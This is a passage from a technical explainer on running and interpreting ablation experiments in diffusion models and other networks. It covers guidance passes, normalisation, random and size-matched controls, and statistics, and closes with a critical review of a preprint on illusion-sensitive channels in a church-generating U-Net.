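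| Factor per step | First step only | Last step only | All 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correction) | 0.14 | 1 | 8.8 |
| 1.1 (growth) | 6.1 | 1 | 57 |

When later steps correct changes, the effect of ablating a channel at only the first step almost disappears, but ablating it at every step still has a large effect. A result from one timestep is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing the channel at every step. In a real network the correction factor isn't fixed, and the network may correct some changes while amplifying others. Ranka and Chopra ran some of their tests with a single denoising step as well as with 20, because in a single-step run no later steps can undo the change.

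The normal and ablated runs also need the same starting noise and, if the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the same random numbers. Otherwise the images would differ even without an ablation.

### Choosing layers and positions

A hook on one layer removes the channel there, but later layers may compute the same information again. Hooks on every layer prevent this but disturb the model much more. The choice matters especially for the massive activations in diffusion transformers.

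In a U-Net, the location of the removed channel also determines what kind of information is lost. *Dynamic Importance in Diffusion U-Net for Enhanced Image Synthesis* (2025) cites earlier work in which the main path through the network did most of the denoising, while the skip connections supplied fine detail to the decoder. It also tracks how the importance of the U-Net's transformer blocks changes during generation. A layer that matters at an early timestep may matter much less at a late one, so the right layer to choose may depend on the timestep.

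The mask can also vary over positions. *One-Step is Enough* (2024), which adds and subtracts learned features, multiplies each feature by a map of weights so that the change affects only part of the image. Ablating a channel in only one region leaves the rest of the image for comparison. But convolutions and attention layers move information between positions, so a later layer may restore the removed property using information from outside the region. This is a particular problem for visual illusions, which depend on what surrounds the region people are looking at.

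### The two passes of classifier-free guidance

Text-to-image models often run the network twice at each timestep, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference. This is classifier-free guidance:

ε̂ = ε_u + w · (ε_p − ε_u)

ε_p is the noise prediction with the prompt, ε_u the prediction without it, and w the guidance weight, often around 7.5. Suppose an ablation shifts a prediction by δ. If the hook acts only in the prompted pass, the combined prediction moves by 7.5δ. If it acts only in the unprompted pass, the prediction moves by −6.5δ. If it acts in both and shifts both equally, the two effects mostly cancel and leave just δ.

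*One-Step is Enough* observed such a cancellation when it added the same feature in both passes of SDXL. It solved this by adding the feature in the prompted pass and subtracting it in the other. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) also adds directions to the activations, but only in the prompted pass.

Clearing the channel in both the prompted and unprompted passes shows how the model behaves without it. Clearing it in the prompted pass alone combines predictions from an ablated network and an intact one, and the guidance weight then magnifies general damage along with any specific effect. Neither option is automatically right. Much of the software processes both passes as a single batch, so an ordinary hook affects both, whether or not the researcher intended this.

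### Group normalisation

The U-Net of Ho and colleagues uses group normalisation, which divides a layer's channels into groups and rescales each group by its own statistics:

a′ = γ · (a − μ) / σ + β

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all channels and positions in the group, and γ and β are learned constants for each channel. Because the channels in a group share μ and σ, changing one of them changes the output for the others.

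Take a group of four channels with a single position each and values of 10, 2, 4 and 4. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation 3. Ignoring γ and β, the normalised values are:

| State of channel 1 | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged (10) | 1.67 | −1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| set to zero | −1.51 | −0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| set to its mean, here 8 | 1.61 | −1.15 | −0.23 | −0.23 |

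Zeroing only channel 1 also turns channels 3 and 4 from slightly negative to clearly positive. Channel 1 then reaches the next layer as −1.51 instead of 0. Replacing channel 1 with its mean barely affects the other channels.

Real groups are larger, so removing a single channel has less effect on the group's shared statistics. A common setting is 512 channels in 32 groups, which puts 16 in each group. But removing 140 of the 512 takes out more than four per group on average. If the hook is placed after the normalisation instead, the shared statistics don't change, and only the selected channels change at that point.

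Diffusion transformers use layer normalisation, which normalises all the coordinates of a token as one group. Suppose 1,151 coordinates have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one coordinate has a value of 100. The standard deviation over all of them is about 3.1. Zeroing the large coordinate lowers it to 1, which makes every other normalised value about three times larger. Any damage that follows could come from this rescaling rather than from the loss of information in the large channel.

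### Residual connections

Residual connections let a channel's value bypass a block. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that each block in a diffusion transformer starts training by passing its input through unchanged, because its scaling factors start at zero.

If a channel enters a block with a value of 4 and the block adds 3, setting the block's own output to zero leaves 4, while setting the channel to zero after the addition removes all 7. Kousar and Zia intervened before the addition because they wanted to know what one block contributes.

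A hook after the addition creates a separate problem when the readout is in the next layer. Suppose the channel is 7 in one region of an image and 4 in another, and the next layer adds 1 to it in both regions, whatever its value. The readout is then 8 in one region and 5 in the other, a difference of 3. Ablation sets the channel to 0, so the readout becomes 1 in both regions and the difference drops by 100%. This happens even though the next layer never used the channel, because the residual connection carries the ablated value into the readout.

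The researcher can separate the two possibilities by measuring the next layer's output before it is added, or by leaving the removed channels out of the readout. In the example, either measurement would show no effect.

Ranka and Chopra's data provide weak evidence that the same values persist across layers. Channel 311 had the largest effect size in the last encoder layer they examined (d = 1.62) and in two bottleneck layers (d = 1.64 and 1.59). They suggest that it is the dominant illusion-sensitive feature. If residual connections link these layers, one signal copied forward would produce the same pattern, so the three effect sizes may not be independent findings.

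### States the network never meets

A common objection to ablation is that it pushes the network into states that never occur in normal use. The resulting damage may then show how the network responds to those states rather than what the channel normally does.

The usual fix is to replace the activation with a value from real inputs, which helps with extreme values such as the zero in the earlier example. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) argues that a mean is much less likely than a zero to give later components off-distribution inputs, because it preserves what the component normally contributes. In its experiments, zeroing disrupted the model so much that more components had to be kept for it to perform well.

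But a value that occurs in real pictures may never occur together with the values of the other channels. In the invented tree network, channels A and B are both 1 for a picture with a tree and both 0 for one without. Zeroing A in a picture with a tree gives A = 0 and B = 1, a pair that no real picture produces. Resampling A from a picture without a tree gives the same pair. If half the pictures contain trees, replacing A with its mean sets it to 0.5, a value that neither channel ever takes.

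Grant, Han and colleagues proved a general version of this point in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose the natural values of two channels fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge, but taking one coordinate from each gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and outside the disc. Unless the natural values fill a box aligned with the channels, some such combinations will fall outside the shape they fill, given enough of them. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured a shift away from natural activations in three common intervention methods.

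Such a shift may be harmless. If the next layer uses only the sum of two channels, raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 has no effect on it. Grant and colleagues contrast this with shifts that activate hidden pathways. Suppose the tree network also had a channel that blurs the picture and is active only when A and B differ. This channel would be inactive for every real image, but zeroing A would activate it, and the researcher might conclude that A was needed for a sharp image. Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the claim being tested, because a shift that leaves the final picture intact can still invalidate a claim about the layers in between.

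Li and Janson doubt that staying on the natural distribution is a workable standard for internal channels. The other channels in a layer often determine a channel's value almost exactly, so nearly any replacement creates an unnatural combination of values. One could instead draw a replacement that fits the other channels, but if those channels determine the value, the replacement will be close to the original and the ablation will remove almost nothing.

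Another remedy is to train the network with dropout, which zeroes random channels during training so that the network learns to treat a zero as missing information. Li and Janson point out that this produces a different network from the one under study. Dropout also encourages the network to spread each computation over many channels, which makes any single channel harder to interpret.

No replacement value avoids the objection entirely, but researchers can check whether a conclusion depends on the one they chose. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) kept its sets of attention heads fixed and compared removal with copying activations in both directions. Spoofing is a serious possibility if an effect appears under only one replacement, and less likely if the effect persists under zeros, means and resampled values. Even then, all three can produce the same impossible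 combination, as they nearly do in the tree network.

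## Measuring the change and ruling out general damage

An ablation can mislead even if it gives the same result with zeros, means and resampled values. The readout may fail to detect the behaviour, or the removal may damage everything the network does, including the property under study.

### What each readout misses

The most sensitive way to measure an ablation's effect is usually to look at a signal in a later layer. The researcher compares that signal between two conditions, such as a region with an illusion and a control region, and checks whether removing channels earlier in the network shrinks the difference. However, the change may not affect the final image. A residual connection can also carry the ablated values directly into the layer being measured.

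Pixel error is the mean squared difference between the ablated image and the unablated one from the same noise seed. It includes any change, whether or not it relates to the property. For example, if a bird of 16 by 16 pixels disappears from a 256 by 256 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, and each of the bird's pixels changes by 0.5, the error is about 0.001. If the whole image becomes brighter by 0.05, which a viewer might not notice, the error is 0.0025.

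A detector's score measures one property of an image. Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network to count trees and windows in GAN images. But a detector trained on ordinary photographs may also detect no tree when the ablation has smeared the whole image.

Yes-or-no scores can also miss an ablation's effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) demonstrates this with GPT-2 small, which solved 0% of a set of addition problems and 99.5% of a copying task. No ablation could lower the addition score, and an ablation could make the right answers in the copying task much less probable without changing any of the model's answers. Huang therefore measured the log probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases. A detector's confidence, taken before any threshold, has the same advantage.

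Text-image similarity comes from a network such as CLIP, which turns a caption and a picture into two vectors whose angle is then measured. It works well for broad content and style but is much less reliable for counts, positions and small details. A property that the caption doesn't mention may hardly affect the score.

Measures of image quality over many samples, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance, are useful for detecting general damage. They don't measure how any single image changed, and a property that appears in 1% of the images could vanish with little effect on the distance.

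### Percentages and small denominators

Researchers often report a change in a signal as a percentage reduction:

reduction = 100 × (D₀ − D₁) / D₀

D₀ is the signal before ablation and D₁ is the signal after it. A fall from D₀ = 4.0 to D₁ = 2.25 is a reduction of 43.75%. A fall from 0.1 to −0.1 is a reduction of 200%, although the signal moved by only 0.2, compared with 1.75 in the first example.

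Averaging such percentages over images can give a strange result:

| Image | Before | After | Raw difference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 43.75% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 200% |

The mean reduction is 94.6%, which is not close to the reduction in any of the three images. Most of it comes from image 3, where the ablation changed the signal least. The median is 43.75%. Averaging the signals before taking the percentage gives 44.4%. This method is usually safer, but it fails in the same way if positive and negative signals nearly cancel in the average. The raw difference avoids the problem because it has no denominator.

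Error can increase by more than 100% because it has no upper limit, whereas a signal that shrinks by more than 100% falls below zero. Roy (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, removed groups of layers from a diffusion model trained on faces. Removing the middle layers raised the mean squared error from 0.0246 to 0.0624, about two and a half times its original value, which he reports as a degradation of 153.8%.

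### How a bootstrap interval works

A bootstrap interval estimates how much a result depends on the particular images in the test. With 35 images, the computer draws 35 at random with replacement, so some images appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the result on this sample, then repeats the draw and the calculation several thousand times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. Each draw must keep an image's ablated and unablated measurements together, because the test compares the two for each image.

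For the three images in the table, one resample in 27 contains only image 3 and gives 200%, and another one in 27 contains only image 2 and gives 40%. Each is more common than the 2.5% cut off at either end, so the 95% interval runs from 40% to 200%. Ranka and Chopra had far more images, but their 43.8% reduction still has an interval of 23.4% to 180.2%. They attribute the upper end to resamples in which the signal changes sign. Resamples with a small average in the denominator would also raise it.

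An interval that excludes zero shows that the ablation probably has some effect on images like these. It provides no evidence that the effect is specific to the chosen channels. It also covers only the variation between images, not between noise seeds or separately trained copies of the model.

### Random sets of equally many channels

Removing 140 of a layer's 512 channels could weaken nearly any signal that passes through the layer. The usual control removes 140 random channels from the same layer, many times over, and measures the same readout. If B is the number of random sets and k the number that change the readout at least as much as the selected set, the empirical p-value is

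p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

The extra 1 counts the selected set, which would be another random draw if the selection rule were worthless. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), software often leaves it out, which understates the p-value by about 1/B and can produce an impossible value of exactly zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the formula and gives the conditions under which it is exact. With five random sets, p cannot fall below 1/6, or about 0.17, however large the real effect is. With 500 sets, as in Ranka and Chopra's main test, the minimum is about 0.002.

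A random set of 140 channels drawn from all 512 in the layer contains about 38 of the selected channels on average. This makes the control somewhat conservative, because ablating a random set causes some of the same damage as ablating the selected one. Drawing only from the other 372 channels gives a cleaner contrast, but the selected set is then no longer a possible draw, so the reasoning behind the formula applies less exactly.

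When the selected parts come from several layers, the random ones should also come from several layers. Huang picked the five attention heads whose removal most hurt GPT-2's copying, four of them in the first two layers. On new examples, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 draws of either kind reached 0.412, so p was 0.001. Huang removed each head separately and averaged the effects, so the control draws needed no further runs. Removing 140 channels at once requires a separate run for each random set.

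*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) states the general rule for such controls. The random set should match the chosen set in every way it can, such as the number of features and their distribution over layers, and differ only in its link to the concept.

Doing more damage than the random sets may not be enough if those sets also do a lot of damage. *Prune to Probe* (2026), which zeroes coordinates inside language models to test how stable a decision is, rejects a case when random removals move the readout substantially, even if the chosen removal moves it much further. In such a case the network is fragile at that point, so the extra damage is hard to attribute to one mechanism.

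### Matching the size of the disturbance

Zeroing two sets with the same number of channels can remove very different amounts of activation. Suppose the 140 selected channels have a typical value of 5 and the others a typical value of 1. Zeroing the selected set moves the layer's activation vector by √140 × 5, or about 59, while zeroing 140 random channels from the others moves it by only about 12. A selection rule that favours strongly active channels could outperform random selection for this reason alone.

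*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), a study of written reasoning in language models, therefore matches its control set to the length of the removed vector, adding random features one by one until their combined contribution is about as long as that of the tested features. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, instead compares each feature with the ten others closest to it in mean activation and in the length of their direction.

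Neither solution always works. In the example above, matching the 140 strong channels would take 3,500 weak ones, but the layer has only 512 channels.

Another option is to divide the effect by the length of the disturbance. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) shows how much this can matter when comparing the rarest features of a trained sparse autoencoder with features from a randomised one. The trained features did worse by raw effect, with an estimated ratio of 0.68, but better per unit of length, with a ratio of 1.69. Both results were statistically significant and came from the same features and runs. But division assumes that damage grows in proportion to length. If doubling the length quadruples the damage, the larger disturbance still looks worse after the division.

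### The size-matched nulls in MambaVision

Kousar and Zia matched the size exactly without looking for other channels. They studied MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence. It is not a diffusion model, but the method works on any network with residual connections.

Mean ablation replaces a block's output x with its average x̄. This is equivalent to adding a disturbance Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream, the running sum to which every block adds its output. As a control, Kousar and Zia added the same disturbance with its entries shuffled among the channels. If Δ is (3, −1, 0, 2), a shuffled version is (0, 3, 2, −1). It has the same length and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. They used ten shuffles per block, each fixed for all images, and a second control that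 flips the signs of random entries, as in (3, 1, 0, −2).

The content effect C is the accuracy under the shuffled disturbance minus the accuracy under the real ablation, in percentage points. A positive C means that losing this particular block's output hurts more than an arbitrary disturbance of the same size. Kousar and Zia measured it on 50,000 images for three sizes of MambaVision and for two classifiers without Mamba blocks, Swin-T and DeiT-Small:

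| Model | Blocks tested | Mean accuracy loss per block | Real ablation significantly worse | Shuffled version significantly worse | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 12 | 0.34 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 12 | 0.21 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 15 | 0.11 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 12 | 1.66 | 6 | 2 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 12 | 2.10 | 5 | 2 | 0.91 |

All 39 MambaVision ablations lowered accuracy, but in 36 of them the loss was not significantly larger than the loss from a shuffled disturbance of equal size.

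Kousar and Zia also ran an equivalence test, because a non-significant difference does not prove that two effects are equal. They decided to treat an average content effect within 0.10 points of zero as negligible, setting this margin after a pilot but before the main runs. For MambaVision-T, the 90% interval ran from −0.044 to +0.016, which is inside the margin.

In MambaVision-T, removing block L2B4 lowered the score by 1.13 points, but the shuffled disturbances lowered it by more, 1.29 points on average. The control therefore overturns the conclusion of an ordinary ablation study, which would call L2B4 the most important block because removing it lowered the score most. L2B4 also received the largest disturbance of all the blocks relative to the residual stream, and it sits at a sensitive place. Sensitivity varies a lot between places, since disturbances of about the same size at two other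 blocks lowered the score by 0.58 and 0.08 points.

The two comparison models show that the test can detect content. In the second layer of DeiT-Small, the real ablation lowered the score by 9.7 points and the shuffled version by 5.4. In the first layer, however, the real ablation lowered it by 1.4 points and the shuffled version by 10.1. Shuffling has a flaw: it can move large values into channels that are normally small, which is itself a severe disturbance. Diffusion transformers with massive activations would probably have the same problem under zero ablation, because the shuffled disturbance would include the huge values. The sign-flip control keeps each channel's magnitude in place, and for MambaVision-T it led to the same conclusion as shuffling.

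The small losses make the result less dramatic, because a block whose removal loses only 0.1 points can't have a content effect of 1 point. The content share in the table divides the typical content effect by the typical loss, with a correction for noise. A share of 0 means the shuffled versions account for all the damage. By this measure MambaVision-T is about level with Swin-T, and only DeiT-Small stands out. Kousar and Zia conclude that MambaVision is unusual mainly in how little damage the loss of any single block does.

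Removing all six of MambaVision-T's attention blocks together lowered its accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block separately. Shuffling the six disturbances independently lowered accuracy by only 4.2 points. That comparison is a little unfair, because real disturbances that point in similar directions add up, and independent shuffles destroy this alignment. Using one common shuffle for all the blocks in a stage lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, still far less than 20.6. The blocks do carry content that the classifier needs, but they can partly replace one another, like channels B and C in the invented tree network.

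The conclusion also depends on the measure. Nearly every block of MambaVision-T differed significantly from its shuffled version in the log-probability of the correct class, some in one direction and some in the other. The rank of the correct class among the 1,000 classes hardly differed. Kousar and Zia infer that the blocks affect the classifier's confidence more than its choice of class.

A single shuffle can also give misleading results. Three blocks of MambaVision-B appeared to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points with one shuffle, but only 0.00 to 0.09 with ten.

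For diffusion models, the most relevant extra test may be the one on noisy images. On 10,000 images with added Gaussian noise, the real ablation of the first Mamba block did 4.1 points more damage than its shuffled version. On clean images, the gap was 0.08 points and not significant. For L2B4, the shuffled version did 4.0 points more damage than the real one. Because a diffusion model's input ranges from almost clean to pure noise, a size-matched control that works at one timestep may not work at another.

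### New images and other thresholds

To avoid circular analysis, Huang selected heads using one set of 100 word sequences and tested them on another set of 100. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both sets, with a correlation of 0.974.

With only 35 images, setting half aside would leave very few for selecting channels or for measuring the ablation. Cross-validation uses every image for both, but never in the same round. In the five-fold version, the researcher selects channels on 28 images, measures the ablation on the other seven, and repeats with new groups until each image has been tested once. The leave-one-out version selects on 34 images and tests on the remaining one, once for each of the 35 images. Ranka and Chopra used both versions, and in the leave-one-out version the signal shrank in 32 of the 35 held-out images.

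Leave-one-out produces one percentage per image. A few images with tiny baselines can distort the mean, so the median is the better summary. Any two selections also share 33 of their 34 images, so the procedure gives little information about whether 35 new images would lead to the same channels.

A threshold sweep repeats the experiment with stricter and looser selection rules. If a result appears at an effect size of 0.5 but disappears at 0.45 and 0.55, chance is a likely explanation. A reduction that grows as the threshold falls is weaker support than it seems, because a lower threshold removes more channels. Each threshold needs random sets of its own size, as these invented numbers show:

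| Channels removed | Reduction, selected | Reduction, random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| 100 | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| 300 | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

Removing 300 channels produces the largest reduction, but most of it would have happened anyway. The set of 100 channels gives the clearest evidence of a specific effect.

### A behaviour that should survive

If channels are specific to trees, removing them should not affect generated cars and faces. Comparison with random sets of channels doesn't test this, because a set can do far more damage than a random one if it contains channels that the network needs to generate any image.

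Huang's five heads may be such a case. They passed both random controls on the copying task, but removing them also hurt the unrelated addition problems. The average damage to copying exceeded the damage to addition by 0.139, but 7.8% of random draws would be expected to show a gap at least that large (p = 0.078). In a repeat with 500 examples, the gap fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. Huang concludes that the heads matter for copying but that the evidence doesn't show that they are specific to it.

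The contrast was much sharper in a study of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and are not diffusion models either. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse-autoencoder features behind spatial reasoning, such as telling whether a cup is above or below a table. They removed a feature by deleting its direction from the activations at the text positions in every layer, then measured accuracy on spatial questions and on general questions about images.

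Their basic rule selected features that were active more often on spatial questions than on general ones. Two filters could narrow the choice. The wording filter kept a feature only if it stayed active when a neutral prompt replaced the spatial question. The adaptation filter kept features that respond to images and whose directions had changed most when the underlying language model learned to process them. The results for the model PaliGemma 2 were:

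| Selection rule | Change on spatial questions | Change on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| random features | −0.5% | −0.2% |
| more active on spatial questions | −15.1% | −25.9% |
| the same, and responsive to images | −15.9% | −26.3% |
| the same as the basic rule, with the wording filter | −14.6% | −24.4% |
| the basic rule with the adaptation filter | −1.0% | −0.2% |
| the basic rule with both filters | −12.3% | −0.1% |

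Three of the rules caused the largest drops on spatial questions, about 15%, far more than removing random features did. But the same removals cut general performance by 24% to 26%, so the loss on spatial questions may just be general damage. The rule with both filters had a smaller effect on spatial questions and almost none elsewhere, which is much better evidence of a link to spatial reasoning.

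For a closer comparison, Batra and colleagues removed the same features and asked about non-spatial relations, such as whether a person wears or holds something. Removing the "right side of" feature lowered accuracy on spatial questions about that relation by 30.6% but did not change accuracy on the non-spatial questions. The general questions alone could not have ruled out a loss of accuracy on all questions about relations.

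The 12.3% probably overstates the effect on new questions, because it is the average for ten features that Batra and colleagues ranked by the size of their drop, and each feature's test questions came from the examples that activated it most. These selection choices don't explain the 24% to 26% losses under the other rules.

Detector scores can also be misleading when an ablation damages the model generally. In the same study, Batra and colleagues tested safety features by measuring how often the model went along with a harmful request. Removing some candidate features lowered that rate because the model stopped producing coherent text, not because it refused, and they had to filter these cases out afterwards. Similarly, if an ablation made a diffusion model produce only noise, it would get a perfect score on a test for the absence of trees.

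### Positive controls

When an ablation changes nothing, the researcher needs to show that the same test could have found a change. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) did this for a model trained on gene activity. Removing the feedforward output at the layers thought to handle gene regulation left the prediction score unchanged at 0.704. The same removal at layer 8 lowered the score by a tiny but statistically significant 0.005, which showed that the code worked and that the score could change, at least for damage at that layer.

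Kousar and Zia used a positive control to check a different intervention. Mamba blocks adjust some of their internal settings to each input, and freezing those settings in one block of MambaVision-T lowered its score by at most 0.23 points. To test whether the freezing worked, they applied the same code to a small Mamba language model copying random sequences, a task that depends on these adjustments. Freezing either of two settings throughout the model reduced its copying accuracy from 19% to zero.

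Faulty code can also ablate the wrong part of the model. While checking an existing program, Huang found that its hook cleared part of the attention layer's output after the layer had already mixed the contributions of all its heads, so it removed a slice of all twelve heads instead of a single head. Its effects had almost no correlation with those of the corrected version (0.057), and the two versions had no heads in common among their five most important. Huang's new code includes tests that it clears exactly the requested head.

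In a diffusion model, a positive control should change the same property in the same readout, using a method already known to work. For trees, the control could inject activations from a picture with a tree at a layer where earlier work has shown that this produces a tree. Zeroing the entire bottleneck is less informative, because a readout that detects a ruined picture may still miss a subtle change. Ranka and Chopra injected illusion activations and found no shift in the pixels, but their comparison injection at a decoder layer produced no shift either, so it could not serve as a positive control.

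## Illusion-sensitive channels: the effect on the next layer

A grey patch looks lighter to people on a dark background than on a light one. Some neural networks trained on photographs shift colours in the same direction. *The Art of Deception* (2024) found that a diffusion model reproduced such shifts in its pixels and matched human illusions better than older models of vision did. In a July 2026 preprint, Ranka and Chopra found channels inside the network that respond differently to two patches of the same colour, zeroed them, and measured how much of the difference remained one layer later.

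### The pictures and the signal

The 35 colour illusions come from GVIL, a collection for testing whether vision-language models respond to illusions as people do. Each picture contains two regions, a and b, with the same physical colour but different surroundings. Each picture also has a counterpart that shows the objects on a plain white background, which removes the illusion.

The main model was Google's *ddpm-ema-church-256*, a U-Net with 113.7 million parameters that generates pictures of churches. Ranka and Chopra added noise to each illusion up to timestep 50, where the picture is still clear, and ran the network once. For each layer they then computed

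Δ = (average activation in region a) − (average activation in region b)

A layer has hundreds of channels, so Ranka and Chopra first combined them into one map. They tried four ways: the largest value at each position, the mean, the standard deviation, and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). In the bottleneck's attention layer, the effect size of Δ over the 35 pictures was 0.66 with the largest value and between 0.36 and 0.39 with the other three. They call the largest value their primary metric for observations, but they don't state which metric they used for the ablation.

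Δ compares regions that contain the same coloured patch in two different settings, so a channel that only registers the background colour could also appear illusion-sensitive. The regions are rectangular boxes that still include some of the local background after being shrunk by 10%. Each position on the bottleneck's coarse map also covers a large block of pixels, and earlier layers have already mixed in information from further away.

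Two of Ranka and Chopra's checks suggest that the immediate surroundings matter most. They rotated each picture by 180 degrees and pasted the original boxes back in place, which changes the distant surroundings but keeps the near ones. Δ in the attention layer was 3.24 before the rotation and 3.49 after, a difference well within chance. When they shuffled the pixels inside region a, the effect size fell from 0.66 to 0.21.

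### Choosing the layers and the channels

Ranka and Chopra named three layers in advance because they expected the bottleneck to concentrate the signal. Their permutation test gave p-values of 0.116 for the last encoder layer, 0.017 for the first bottleneck layer (mid_resnet_0, a convolutional block), and 0.028 for the attention layer that follows it (mid_attn_0). The two bottleneck results are decent evidence of a difference between the regions, though neither would quite pass a Bonferroni correction for three layers.

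The location of the signal is specific to the church model. In a similar model trained on faces, the same bottleneck layers showed negligible effects, and the signal peaked in the decoder. It also peaked in the decoder of a model trained on bedrooms. Ranka and Chopra report the internal ablation only for the church model.

Ranka and Chopra also compared types of network. The largest effect size in any layer was between 0.57 and 0.98 in six denoising models, and between 0.21 and 0.49 in four image classifiers. They conclude that training a network to remove noise matters more than its architecture. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the largest of many effect sizes tends to be high by chance. In the church model's permutation test, the largest value exceeded 0.69 in 5% of the rounds, so the bedroom model's 0.57 would be unremarkable in a search of that size. One of three untrained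 copies of the church network also passed the threshold in the attention layer at timestep 50, so a signal there evidently doesn't require training.

For the ablation, Ranka and Chopra computed an effect size, d, for each of the 512 channels in the first bottleneck layer. The absolute value of d was at least 0.5 for 140 channels. Activation was higher in region a (positive d) for 56 of these and higher in region b (negative d) for the other 84.

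### Zeroing the 140 channels

Zeroing all 140 channels reduced Δ in the attention layer by 43.8% (bootstrap interval 23.4% to 180.2%). The raw change in Δ had an effect size of 0.85 over the 35 pictures (interval 0.55 to 1.24), so the ablation clearly changed the readout.

Ranka and Chopra then zeroed 500 random sets of 140 channels from the same layer. This reduced Δ by 4.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points, and the middle 95% of results ranged from a rise of 21.4% to a fall of 28.2%. The reported p-value of 0.008 means that only three or four of the 500 random sets reduced Δ by at least as much as the selected set. The selected set's effect is therefore unlikely to be due only to the number of channels removed.

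The selected set might still have disturbed the network more strongly than the random sets did. When Ranka and Chopra zeroed channels in this layer and reconstructed the image from timestep 50, the selected set changed the image by about 18% more than random sets did, in mean squared error. That difference is small compared with the gap in Δ, though image error only indirectly measures how much activation each set removes.

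Zeroing a random 140 of the 512 channels (27% of the layer) reduces Δ by only 4.7% on average, which is a little odd. Zeroing all 512 would reduce Δ by exactly 100%, because every position would then enter the attention layer with the same values and leave it with the same values. If each channel contributed a fixed share, random sets of 140 would reduce Δ by 27% on average, so the contributions don't simply add up. One possible reason is how the readout combines channels. If it takes the largest value at each position, for instance, removing a channel matters only where that channel held the largest value.

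The bootstrap interval suggests that Ranka and Chopra used a metric other than the largest value. With the largest value, the average Δ is 3.9 standard errors above zero, so resamples should rarely bring it close enough to zero to produce a reduction of 180%. With any of the other three metrics, it is only 2.1 to 2.3 standard errors above zero, which fits the wide interval better. This inference from the published numbers could be wrong.

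### Figures that disagree

Several of the preprint's figures don't fit together. The appendix on random sets gives a z-score of 2.70, meaning that the selected set did better than the random average by 2.70 standard deviations. It also states that the selected set had 8.3 times the average effect of a random one. A reduction of 43.8% would give different values:

- z = (43.8 − 4.7) / 12.6 = 3.1
- ratio = 43.8 / 4.7 = 9.3

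The reduction calculated from the printed z-score is 38.7%, and from the printed ratio it is 39.0%. Ranka and Chopra describe the fall from 43.8% to 21.8% in cross-validation as a shrinkage of about 43%, but it is 50%. A 43% shrinkage to 21.8% would start from about 38%, which is close to both calculated values.

Three independent errors are unlikely to agree this closely. Most likely, an earlier version of the experiment gave a reduction of about 39%, and some of the text kept the old numbers. This barely weakens the main claim, since 39% is still far above the random average. But the p-value of 0.008 may also come from the earlier version, in which case the correct p-value for the 43.8% reduction could be lower.

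The subgroup counts also disagree. The threshold sweep lists 84 channels with a negative d and 56 with a positive one, or 140 in total, while the appendix on random sets lists 104 and 81, or 185 in total. A different selection rule may explain the difference. Interpolation between the sweep's counts suggests that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% would select roughly 190 channels, and Ranka and Chopra used a significance rule of this kind in at least one version of the ablation. If that explanation is right, their subgroup p-values (0.010 for the negative channels and 0.765 for the positive ones) are for larger groups than the 84 and 56.

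However, a set of 185 channels wouldn't explain the 39%. In the sweep, 140 channels give 43.8% and 268 give 49.4%, so 185 should give a figure between those two.

### Stricter and looser thresholds

Ranka and Chopra repeated the ablation with several cutoffs. The table gives the results for all channels above each cutoff, and for those with a negative d alone:

| Minimum effect size | All channels | Reduction in Δ | 95% interval | Negative d only | Reduction in Δ |
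|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 341 | 59.5% | 43.0% to 154.0% | 186 | 56.6% |
| 0.3 | 268 | 49.4% | 31.0% to 155.9% | 147 | 45.1% |
| 0.5 | 140 | 43.8% | 23.4% to 180.2% | 84 | 36.2% |
| 0.8 | 44 | 9.1% | 2.7% to 38.2% | 19 | 9.3% |

The reduction was significant at cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.3 as well as 0.5, compared with random sets of the same size (p < 0.01 for each). It was not significant at 0.8 or 1.0, which Ranka and Chopra attribute to the small number of channels.

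The sweep also shows roughly which channels produce the effect. The 44 channels with an effect size of at least 0.8 account for 9.1 points of the reduction, or 0.21 points each. Adding the 96 channels with effect sizes between 0.5 and 0.8 increases the reduction by another 34.7 points, or 0.36 points each. The most responsive channels therefore contributed less per channel than the moderately responsive ones, and most of the reported effect appears only when the weaker channels are included.

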